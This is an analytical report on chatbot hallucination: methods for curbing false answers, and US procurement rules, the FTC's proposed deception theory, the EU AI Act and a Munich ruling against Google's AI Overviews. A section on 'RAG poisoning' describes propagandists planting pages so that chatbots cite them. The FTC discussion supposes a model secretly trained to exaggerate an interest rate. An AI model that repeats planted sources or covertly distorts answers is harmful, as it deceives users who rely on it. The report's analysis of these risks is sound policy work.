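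The average also combines very different results from different subjects. In the larger model, with 30 billion parameters, accuracy on answered questions almost never fell below the target in mathematics. On AA-Omniscience it fell short by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with about 27 for a model trained only to answer correctly. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the shortfall was 37 points with either kind of training. The method therefore worked worst on the factual questions that a truth rule would mainly cover.

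A fixed penalty is simpler. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged over four sets of questions. The model trained for accuracy received −1 for either declining or answering wrongly.

| Training | Retrieved documents | Right | Wrong | Declined |
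|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No further training | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Rewarded for accuracy | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Rewarded for accuracy | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Penalised only for wrong answers | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Penalised only for wrong answers | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With retrieved documents, the model penalised only for wrong answers gave 29 fewer false answers and 8 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than the model trained for accuracy. It still answered nearly one in five questions wrongly.

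Other experiments also found benefits, but of varying size. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can cut errors significantly without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), making the training reward depend on the requested threshold improved the average score on trivia questions by only 0.036.

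Developers can also leave the model unchanged and withhold its lowest-confidence answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared this with Wei and colleagues' method when both answered 72.7% of a set of trivia questions. A good confidence score identified wrong answers as effectively as the training did, but the trained model still made fewer errors because the training had also improved its answers. A company that cannot retrain a model, perhaps because it rents one from another company, can therefore get much of the benefit of abstention from a filter.

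### Retrieval and its failures

With retrieval, software turns the user's question into a search query, and the model answers from the passages the search returns, usually linking to the pages it used. Each answer takes longer and costs more because the system must run the search and the model must process the extra text.

The gains from retrieval can be large, but they depend on what the model does when the search fails. With retrieval, the untrained Llama model in the table above gave 6 more right answers per hundred questions but no fewer wrong ones, because it declined fewer questions. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model in the study, gave more right answers, and its wrong answers fell from 61% to 47%. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing conclusive. Retrieval also does little to prevent errors such as miscounting letters.

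Retrieving documents does not make a model's confidence reliable. *CalibraRL* (2026) measured an average gap of about 32 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in a system with retrieval. Many of the system's wrong answers had confidence above 0.8, so withholding answers below 0.75 would not have stopped them.

A citation can fail because the source is false or because it doesn't support the claim, as when a chatbot gives the wrong date for when China's Interim Measures took effect and cites the Library of Congress. Software can catch many unsupported claims by comparing each one with the cited passage, and a Munich court has taken the view that an answer can be checked against its sources. But if the source is wrong, a false answer that matches it will pass this check.

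### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Some people publish false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will find it, and chatbots that search the web treat it as a reliable source. InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos, which calls this "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved documents.

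Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. Another 31% used the claims without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them. In one case, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and cited the foundation.

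Subjects that reputable outlets have not covered are the most vulnerable, because a search may find only the planted pages. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models on such subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

These figures don't describe ordinary use. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) report that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier audits suggested, even when asked about stories the Kremlin is promoting. When the models did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro attribute the earlier figures mainly to small samples of models and questions, which are a weak basis for conclusions about chatbots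 in general.

Both results can be right. Greene and Shapiro's result is the better guide to what a typical user sees, while GDI's shows what can happen when a propagandist chooses a subject that nobody else has written about. A chatbot could therefore stay well under a legal ceiling on its average rate of false answers and still give mostly false answers on the subjects propagandists have targeted. A test written before the propagandists published their pages would not include those subjects.

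GDI suggests using a regularly updated exclusion list to keep chatbots away from known malicious sites. This would be cheap, but propagandists can move to new addresses, and whoever keeps the list gains some power over what chatbots report. For a narrow subject such as state benefits, a developer can instead allow only approved sites. The chatbot then can't retrieve a planted page unless someone breaks into an approved site, but it also can't answer anything those sites leave out.

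### Checking answers before users see them

A system can test its own answer by answering the same question more than once. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of asking which protein the drug sotorasib targets. If the answers differ, they are probably guesses.

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it declined to answer. The table gives the results for questions that didn't mention a penalty. The rates of false answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a percentage point.

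| Model | Right, before and after | False, before and after | Reduction in false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | about two-thirds |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | about two-thirds |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | about two-thirds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | about one-third |

The check removed a large share of the false answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a company competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the check improved the scores of all four models, even when the penalty was zero. With a zero penalty, the system chose the better of the two answers instead of declining.

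The method also requires three runs of the model instead of one. The experiment cost $2,779, or roughly three cents per question for each model and scoring rule. That is a small expense for a legal opinion but a large one for a free chatbot that answers millions of questions a day.

The false answers the check missed are mostly ones the model gives consistently. Two random guesses at a birthday would agree only once in 365 attempts, so asking twice catches nearly all guesses. It can't catch a wrong date learned from the training data, because the model will give that date both times. This may be why the check helped Claude least. Claude had already declined a third of the questions, so fewer of its remaining errors may have been guesses.

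Checking a chatbot's answers with a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers 10% of questions wrongly and a second model detects 90% of errors. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 1% of questions still get a false answer. But if a third of the chatbot's errors come from web pages that misled both models, the checker misses all of those and catches 90% of the rest, so 4% of questions get a false answer. Two large models trained on much the same web text will probably share some errors, so a developer should measure the detection rate on the chatbot's actual mistakes rather than infer it from the checker's general accuracy.

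Checking is much easier when the checker has the right answer. In Moon's study, a model that graded replies against an answer key agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of 240 random replies. The medical checker described earlier had a similar advantage because it looked up claims in a database. Users' questions usually have no answer key, but a developer can supply something close to one for subjects that an official handbook covers.

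### Statistical guarantees

Conformal methods turn a confidence score into a bound on the error rate. Suppose a developer wants no more than 3% of questions to receive a false answer. It collects 999 questions that are representative of what users ask, runs the system on all of them, and marks each answer as right or wrong. It then looks for the lowest confidence threshold that meets the condition

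(*k* + 1)/(999 + 1) ≤ 0.03,

where *k* is the number of wrong answers with confidence at or above the threshold. The threshold must therefore leave no more than 29 wrong answers. In use, the system declines any question on which its confidence is lower.

The reasoning is that the next user's question is in effect one more draw from the same pool. Any of the 1,000 questions could equally well have come last, so the chance that the next user's question gets a false answer is at most 3%. The extra 1 in the formula allows for a false answer to that question.

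The bound holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, but the system then has to decline more questions. If a system answers 12% of questions wrongly and its confidence score carries no information, it would have to decline about three-quarters of them to cut wrong answers to 3% of all questions. With a good score, it could decline far fewer.

The 3% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If it answers only 30 questions in a hundred and 3 of those answers are wrong, it meets the bound, although a tenth of its answers are false. The bound is also an average across users. Suppose 90% of questions are in English, with 1% answered falsely, and 10% are in Hindi, with 21% answered falsely. The overall rate is 3%, so the system meets the bound despite the much higher rate in Hindi. A regulator could require a separate threshold for each language, but the developer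 would then need a separate set of marked questions for each.

The guarantee fails if users' questions stop resembling the marked ones. If the share of Hindi questions rose from 10% to 50%, the error rate would rise to 11% even though the system hadn't changed. The guarantee can also fail while the questions stay the same, for example when a new law makes old answers false or somebody plants misleading pages.

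Moon's experiments show that a threshold can work poorly on questions only slightly different from those used to set it. He set a threshold on a model's estimates of its own correctness, a similar procedure without the formal guarantee. With a target of 0.75, a threshold set on the trivia questions in TriviaQA did worse on PopQA, another set of factual questions, than giving the models the option to abstain. Both sets consist of short questions with short answers, and real users' questions vary much more.

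Developers can reduce the problem by grading answers to a new sample of real questions about once a month and resetting the threshold. They would still have no guarantee between a sudden change and the next sample, when people are most likely to ask about a new voting deadline or a product recall.

### Restricting the task

The strongest guarantees come from limiting what the system may produce. In formal mathematics, a model translates a theorem into the language of a proof checker and writes a proof, which the checker rejects if any step is invalid. Failed attempts do no harm because users see only the proofs that pass. The method requires computing power for those failed attempts, plus the work of writing the theorem in formal language.

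The translation of a theorem into a formal statement can still be wrong. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 can be proved. A reader who saw only the words "formally verified" might take this as a claim about ordinary subtraction. An expert still has to compare the formal statement with the theorem, though this usually takes much less work than checking the proof. Proof checkers can't verify a fact such as the date a schoolteacher moved to Leeds, because it doesn't follow from any set of axioms.

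An AI system's medical decisions can't be proved correct, but they can be limited to a short list of options. Utah already allows an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions. Suppose a state went further and let a system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they were made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

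Such a list rules out some errors completely. Ordinary software can block any output that isn't on it, so the system can't prescribe an invented drug or a dangerous one from another field of medicine. The system can still choose the wrong treatment from the list or treat a different skin condition as acne, and the physicians are there to catch those errors.

The stages would also provide evidence of how often such errors occur. If the physicians found no mistakes among the first 500 patients, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.6%. They could not rule out a rate of one in a thousand, because a system with that rate would make no mistakes with 500 patients about 61% of the time. Weekly samples can then show whether the system is getting worse. If its error rate rose to 2%, a sample of 50 prescriptions would include at least one error 64% of the time, and four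 such samples together would include at least one 98% of the time.

These figures depend on physicians recognising the errors they see. A physician who reviews the same photographs and answers as the system may miss the same warning sign. Review also takes physicians' time, which the system is partly meant to save, so a regulator has to decide how much checking to keep once early results look good.

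### Uses that could support an enforceable ceiling

To enforce a ceiling on false answers, a regulator needs an agreed way to recognise them and a sample that resembles real use. The table shows which uses could meet both conditions with current methods.

| Use | Methods | What the ceiling could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A proof checker, and an expert to compare the formal statement with the theorem | Invalid proofs presented as valid, with a limit of zero |
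| Prescribing from a short list | Software that enforces the list, and physicians who review samples | Wrong prescriptions, as judged by the physicians |
| State benefits or voting rules | Retrieval from approved sites, and a confidence threshold that the developer resets regularly | False answers to a current, secret set of questions, with a minimum share answered |
| Summaries of a supplied document | A claim-by-claim comparison with the document | Claims the document doesn't support, whether or not it is true |
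| General conversation | All of the above where they apply | No single figure |

Benefits and voting rules are the most promising of these subjects for a public chatbot, because the government that sets the limit on errors also publishes the correct answers. It could give developers the current rules in a form that software can search, and announce changes before they take effect. Much of the remaining error would come from users leaving out facts that affect the answer, such as where they live. Prompting users for the missing facts would avoid some of those errors but slow the conversation.

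A developer can lower the rate of false answers in general conversation but can't promise a particular rate. Users may ask about anything, the mix of questions changes daily, and many questions have no agreed correct answer. Breaking news is especially difficult because approved sources may not have covered an event when people start asking about it. A developer could still accept a ceiling on the rate of false answers to voting questions inside a general chatbot, if the software recognises those questions and sends them to the restricted system. The regulator would also have to test that step, because any voting question the software missed would get an ordinary answer not covered by the ceiling.

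## Legal duties to aim at accuracy and to disclose limits

American and European lawmakers have mostly told developers to aim at accurate answers, to take reasonable steps towards them, or to disclose where their systems fall short, rather than capping error rates. Some of these rules still open with wording as strict as China's April 2023 draft, and what they require becomes clear only from the evidence officials ask developers for.

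### Buying "truthful" models for the US government

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis," to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

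Read literally, "shall be truthful" requires that no output ever be false, which is the strongest guarantee in the ranking. One wrong date in an answer to a government clerk would violate it.

The clause on uncertainty is more practical, because developers can train models to express uncertainty. But it applies where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, which describes the available evidence rather than what the model has learned. A stranger's birthday may be fully recorded and undisputed in a public register but missing from the model's parameters. The model is then likely to produce a guess, and on a literal reading the clause doesn't require an answer of "I don't know".

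The government's budget office turned the order into instructions in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum usually called M-26-04, tells agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, the known risks and the model's test scores
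- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

A vendor could supply all four without showing how often its model gives false answers to the questions the agency will ask. Cards often include test scores, but Vought doesn't name a test or a passing score.

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for information on what the developer did in training to make answers factual, the instructions the model receives for questions where information is incomplete, its scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and features that make it cite its sources. Vought suggests that public-facing models may need this extra documentation, but advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters. Many vendors are resellers who can pass on only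 what the developer is willing to share with them.

The memorandum is also milder than the order in its penalties. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment. They can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct an identified violation, but not for a false answer alone.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) contains the clause that the department's contracting officers must now put in contracts. The clause redefines truth-seeking as being "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs", with documented limitations. The contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, including curated data, suitable tests and safeguards against hallucination. It must also list the subjects on which the system is less reliable.

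If the government reports repeated or systemic errors, the contractor must correct them at its own expense. A contractor that still fails to comply can lose payment, have the failure recorded in its performance evaluations, and eventually lose the contract. The table shows how the promise weakened between the order and the contract.

| Document | Main demand | What would break it | Place in the ranking |
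|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | Models "shall be truthful" | Read literally, one false answer | No false output ever |
| M-26-04 | Documents, a reporting channel and corrections | Missing documents, or refusal to correct a violation | Disclosure and a light duty of effort |
| Energy Department clause | Reasonable processes, listed weaknesses and corrections | Careless development, hidden weaknesses or an uncorrected pattern of errors | Duty of effort, with duties to aim at truth and disclose limits |

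In its letter, the department also tells contracting officers to put "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in their solicitations. It gives no number, but officers could use this instruction to set a real limit on errors, and they are well placed to do so because they are buying for a particular task. An office that wants summaries of maintenance reports could test each bidder's system on 1,000 of the office's own reports and reject any system that adds unsupported claims to more than 2% of the summaries. The letter does not yet cover the management and operating contracts under which companies and universities run most of the department's national laboratories.

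None of this provides a test of truth for disputed subjects. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the order lists ideas the administration objects to, including unconscious bias and systemic racism. If an official asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring, a truthful answer would say that researchers disagree about how well the standard tests of it predict behaviour. The vendor would have no standard for defending that answer if one user reported it as ideological, or for defending a shorter one if another user reported it as untruthful for leaving out half the evidence.

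The groups accept that the order may well be lawful for the government's own purchases, since a government can generally choose what speech to adopt. The missing test is a smaller problem here than it would be in a law that applied to everyone, because a vendor that disagrees with an agency's idea of truth can sell to other customers. The memorandum also expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

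### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

Rules for the private market raise harder questions. On the day Vought issued his memorandum, Trump signed another order, 14365. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC (2026) responded on 1 July with a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy", which it approved 2–0.

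The proposal rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary, and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), a trade press report, set out how the Commission applies this to AI:

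1. AI companies tell consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output that technology and resources allow. The evidence is marketing, such as xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Consumers believe this. The Commission cites a figure, from a column about Anthropic's research, that people accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.
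3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal therefore misleads them. The Commission's example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what it regards as "historical injustices".
4. The company's motive is no defence, even if it was trying to comply with a state law.
5. The company can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing the other goal. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, and it must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what consumers expect.

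The Federal Trade Commission acknowledges that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy", a passage quoted by Sayyed (2026) in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. A company that tries to give the right answer but produces a hallucination has kept that promise. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the Commission is therefore not concerned about hallucinations "in and of themselves".

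Suppose two chatbots each tell a different saver that the same account pays 5% interest when it pays 3%. The first has no information about the account and guesses. A bank paid the second chatbot's developer to train it to exaggerate. Both savers lose the same amount, but under the FTC's theory only the second developer has deceived its customers.

This is a duty to aim at truth and to disclose any competing aim. A developer can comply today whatever its error rate, provided it sincerely tries to make outputs true and doesn't advertise a lower rate than it achieves. The technical obstacles to guaranteeing true outputs therefore don't prevent compliance.

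Steering is harder to distinguish from technological limits than it seems, because design choices also cause hallucinations. A developer may, for instance, reward guessing to climb a leaderboard. A high rank might count as an undisclosed objective, but the developer could reply that the leaderboard measures accuracy. A company that leaves out a second check because it costs a few cents per question has an even easier defence, since the promise the Commission describes already allows for limited resources.

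The proposal has also been hard to rely on. Comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the Federal Register entry for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a note by another law firm, says a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can issue. Even if the proposal is finalised, the Commission would still have to prove deception in each case.

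### The case for the proposal

Users can't see what a developer trained a model to do, and steering is harder to notice than guessing. The consistency checks described earlier catch many guesses, but they won't catch a chatbot trained to exaggerate an interest rate, because it will give the same figure each time. A competing chatbot might expose the error, but only if a saver thinks to consult one.

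The theory does not need new law either. Free Press, a media policy advocacy group, criticises the new proposal but notes that the FTC has already brought cases over deceptive claims about AI tools (Free Press, 2026).

 

In one of those cases, the company DoNotPay claimed that its product could replace a lawyer. A claim about what a system is designed to do can be checked in the same way, using internal documents and training records.

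Sayyed, whose comment the think tank TechFreedom published, rejects much of the proposal but accepts this core. He thinks people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers' goals differ materially from what those people reasonably expect. He also wants the Commission to keep and expand the exception for hallucinations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, similarly argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of these systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people use them for financial, legal and medical questions.

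### Objections to the proposal

Public Knowledge and its co-signatories object that developers have no neutral model to steer away from, because post-training, which makes a model useful, depends on people's choices about which answers are better. This is a good argument against any rule that tells developers to restore an "unaltered" model. It is a weaker argument against a deception claim, which compares a product with the company's description of it and so does not need a neutral model as a baseline.

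Contested judgments are a problem here too, because many requests have no best answer. Sayyed notes that the Commission's own examples of chatbot use include relationships and spirituality, and argues that no agency can find the objectively best advice about a marriage.

He also doubts that the promise exists. Much of the marketing consists of slogans, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", which the FTC's own 1983 policy on deception would treat as exaggeration that nobody takes literally. When an implied claim isn't clear from the advertisement itself, that policy requires outside evidence, such as surveys, of what consumers understood. The 90% figure shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they think the developer was aiming for, and they may well expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety and legality. The FTC could settle much of this by commissioning a survey.

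Its evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is even weaker. According to Sayyed, that claim rests on one news report about an employee's remarks.

The examples are also politically one-sided. They all concern equity, historical injustice and left-wing ideology, while a footnote exempts limits that developers impose for cybersecurity. Sayyed points out that a consumer who encounters an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what she asked for. The exemption may be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theory of deception, and according to another footnote, the line for bias "may be difficult to draw".

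This selectivity strengthens the free-speech objection. Public Knowledge and the other groups imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, with an agency deciding which papers had put ideology before accuracy and ordering them to carry a permanent disclaimer. They add that a future Commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to display as protected expression. Sayyed notes that the court did not decide whether this protection extends to the design of AI models, a question Justice Barrett raised.

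The newspaper comparison is persuasive for answers about politics but weaker for the bank that paid for a false interest rate. A newspaper that sold favourable product reviews while advertising them as independent would be unlikely to receive protection either.

Civil rights and consumer groups object for a different reason, arguing that correcting bias can make a system more accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of wrongly treating any attempt to address discrimination as a loss of accuracy. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations also asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

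An invented example shows how reducing bias can also improve accuracy. Suppose a developer trains a medical chatbot on text that mostly describes heart attacks in men. Given 100 men and 100 women who are having heart attacks, it recognises 90 of the men's and 60 of the women's. The developer adds more cases involving women, and the figures become 89 and 80. The gap between the sexes has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 9, and the share of all heart attacks recognised has risen from 75% to 84.5%.

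Other corrections make answers false. No woman has been president of the United States, so a model trained to name one for the sake of balance would be wrong. A developer can measure whether a particular correction raises or lowers accuracy, at least where the right answers are available. As PPC Land describes it, the FTC's argument is somewhat narrower than the centre suggests, because it concerns laws that could push developers to distort answers that were already accurate.

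The Commission is referring to Colorado's revised AI Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Commission argues that federal law overrides the Act to the extent that the Act forces companies to deceive consumers. Sayyed's reply that a company could follow the Act and tell its users so seems right. The Commission itself accepts such disclosure as a way to avoid deception, so both laws can apply at once.

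Sayyed would keep a narrower version of the theory, limited to things that an investigator can verify, such as whether the system followed an advertised constraint, consulted the sources it named, or avoided the data that the company promised to avoid. Investigators could check these in logs and training records without any official deciding what is true about history or marriage. This version would not cover a slogan such as "truth-seeking", but it would cover a chatbot that was advertised as comparing financial products independently and ranked them by commission.

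### The European Union's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate clauses on data and accuracy, much like China's draft. Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose.

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no such qualification and would have required the data to be free of errors and complete. As in China, the legislators kept the goal but added a qualification that turned a duty of result into a duty of effort.

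Article 15 requires systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no figure, because the right level depends on the use. But the provider must state the system's level of accuracy, and how it was measured, in the accompanying instructions. The provider must also guard, where appropriate, against attempts to plant misleading material in the training data.

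The duty to publish a figure gives Article 15 more force than the word "appropriate" suggests. Suppose a company sells software that marks school essays and declares that its marks agree with those of experienced teachers 94% of the time. If an inspector tests it on 1,000 similar essays and finds 88% agreement, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The provider has in effect set its own limit of 6% disagreement, and the inspector can hold it to that. A provider could declare a lower figure to be safe, but schools could compare that figure with its competitors'.

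Both articles cover only high-risk systems. These are AI systems in products that already need safety approval from an outside body, such as many medical devices, and systems for listed uses, such as marking exams, screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Companies that break these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

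A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people ask it important questions, so its developer breaches neither article if it gives the wrong date for a new law. The Act does require developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, but not to show that the content is true. A company that adapts such a model to mark exams takes on the duties for high-risk systems. It can check the marked essays it uses for fine-tuning but not the original developer's pretraining text, and the Act doesn't specify how much of that earlier data Article 10 covers.

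This leaves out a use that would suit an enforceable ceiling well. Software that decides who receives a housing benefit is high-risk, but a chatbot that only explains the rules probably is not, even though a wrong explanation could stop someone from applying.

The duties are also not yet in force. In 2026 the EU amended the Act, through a package called the Digital Omnibus, to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Nobody can yet say how strictly authorities will interpret "appropriate" or "the best extent possible".

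### Whether disclosure protects users

All these regimes rely partly on disclosure, which helps only if people can use what they learn. In a 2026 study from Radboud University, people judged a fluent chatbot that made errors to be as credible as a curt one that answered correctly. This suggests that readers are poor at noticing errors for themselves, so they may not be able to use what is disclosed.

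The finding concerns how credible people find a chatbot. It doesn't settle how they would respond to warnings about particular answers, which should help more than a general notice. Suppose a chatbot gives a user 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false, and she has time to check 100. A general notice doesn't help her choose which ones to check, so if she picks at random she will find about five of the false answers. If the chatbot instead marks 100 answers as doubtful, and 30 of those are false, she can find all 30 by checking the marked answers.

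The Energy Department's clause is closer to the second kind of notice, because it requires contractors to name the subjects on which a system is unreliable and to give users guidance. The EU's accuracy figures are also specific, but they go to the organisation that uses the system. For example, a school can use them to compare two essay-marking systems before buying one, while a pupil whose essay gets the wrong mark may never see them.

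The FTC's disclosures have another purpose, which is to help users choose a chatbot. A notice that a chatbot favours its owner's products may persuade a saver to use a different one, though it won't help her spot a false interest rate. It therefore works best if she sees it before choosing, and if the developer of an alternative has been equally frank. Steptoe notes that the Commission gives little guidance on what makes a notice adequate. Users could also start to ignore a prominent notice if it appears on every answer, much as they do with cookie banners.

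Disclosure puts some pressure on developers even if few users read it. A company that must publish an error rate has to measure it first, and publishing a false figure exposes the company to an ordinary deception case. But notices to users don't protect other people about whom a chatbot generates false statements, since those people may never have used it. Defamation and data-protection law give them their own claims.

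## Liability for a particular false statement

A court can hold a company responsible for one false statement without asking whether its system's other answers are true. The judge then has to decide a much narrower question than a regulator would, such as whether a particular publisher cheats its customers. German courts have developed this approach furthest, mostly in cases about Google's search engine.

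### The Munich judgment against Google

Google displays AI Overviews, short texts that a language model writes from web pages, above its ordinary search results. On 20 January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious practices, such as trapping customers in subscriptions, failing to unlock digital content they had paid for, and changing names to make itself harder to identify. Six days later, a second overview also mentioned unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold packages" after supposed phone calls that many customers couldn't remember.

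Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different company and did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

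The publishers went to Munich Regional Court I, which ruled mostly in their favour on 28 May. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), depends on a distinction in German law between direct "interferers", who cause an infringement themselves, and indirect ones, who contribute to someone else's. The Federal Court of Justice has treated search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious infringement. It reasoned that nobody could run a search engine if they had to check every page before linking to it.

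Google argued that the same rule should protect its overviews. The court disagreed and treated the overviews as Google's own statements. The overviews answered the question in new words, under headings that none of the linked pages used, and ended with advice. Above all, they made claims that none of those pages made, including the connection between the publishers and the suspect companies. Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms, so the court held it responsible for the result.

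The court also thought the older rule would leave victims without a remedy. The publishers couldn't sue the websites, which had never made the false connection. If Google had to remove only obvious infringements, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. The reason for protecting search engines didn't apply, because people can find their way around the internet using links alone.

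At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied with a rule from press law, under which a newspaper is responsible for a front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it. An overview is complete in itself, and the court found that nothing in these overviews warned readers they might be unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link.

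### Checking an overview against its sources

The court found that Google could check its overviews, at least by comparing them with the web pages they drew on. It left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, since the publishers had complained twice.

Such a comparison would have caught the worst error here, because no source connected the publishers with the other companies. But applying it strictly to every answer would also remove many correct ones. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the startup Oumi in which 91% of overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. Out of 100 overviews, a strict check would therefore remove about 51 correct answers and leave 40. Google could keep more of them by checking only harmful claims about named people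 and companies.

However, agreement with the sources would not always be enough. Google had to prove the overview's claim about locked content because the claim could damage the publishers' reputation. It produced reviews from customers who complained that they had paid for subscriptions but not received them. The court held that these reviews did not prove the claim, so it treated the claim as untrue and banned it without establishing what had happened to the subscriptions. An overview that attributed the complaints to unverified reviews would probably have been easier to defend.

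Two of the publishers' requests failed, one because of the burden of proof. The first overview stated that a debt collection agency worked with the publishers. The court didn't think this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence against it. The same overview could thus contain both lawful and unlawful unproven claims, depending on how much harm each could do.

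The other request concerned the statement that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The court rejected this request on the ground that the statement appeared in neither overview. This seems to be a mistake, since the screenshot reproduced in the judgment ends with almost exactly those words. A losing party can appeal such errors.

### The order and the risk of recurrence

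By the time of the hearing, Google no longer displayed the two texts. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google argued that this left nothing to prohibit.

LG München I disagreed because Google's own account did not reliably rule out that the system would produce the statements again. Google could have removed the legal risk by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, but had not done so. The court therefore prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims. The order applies beyond Germany and carries a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

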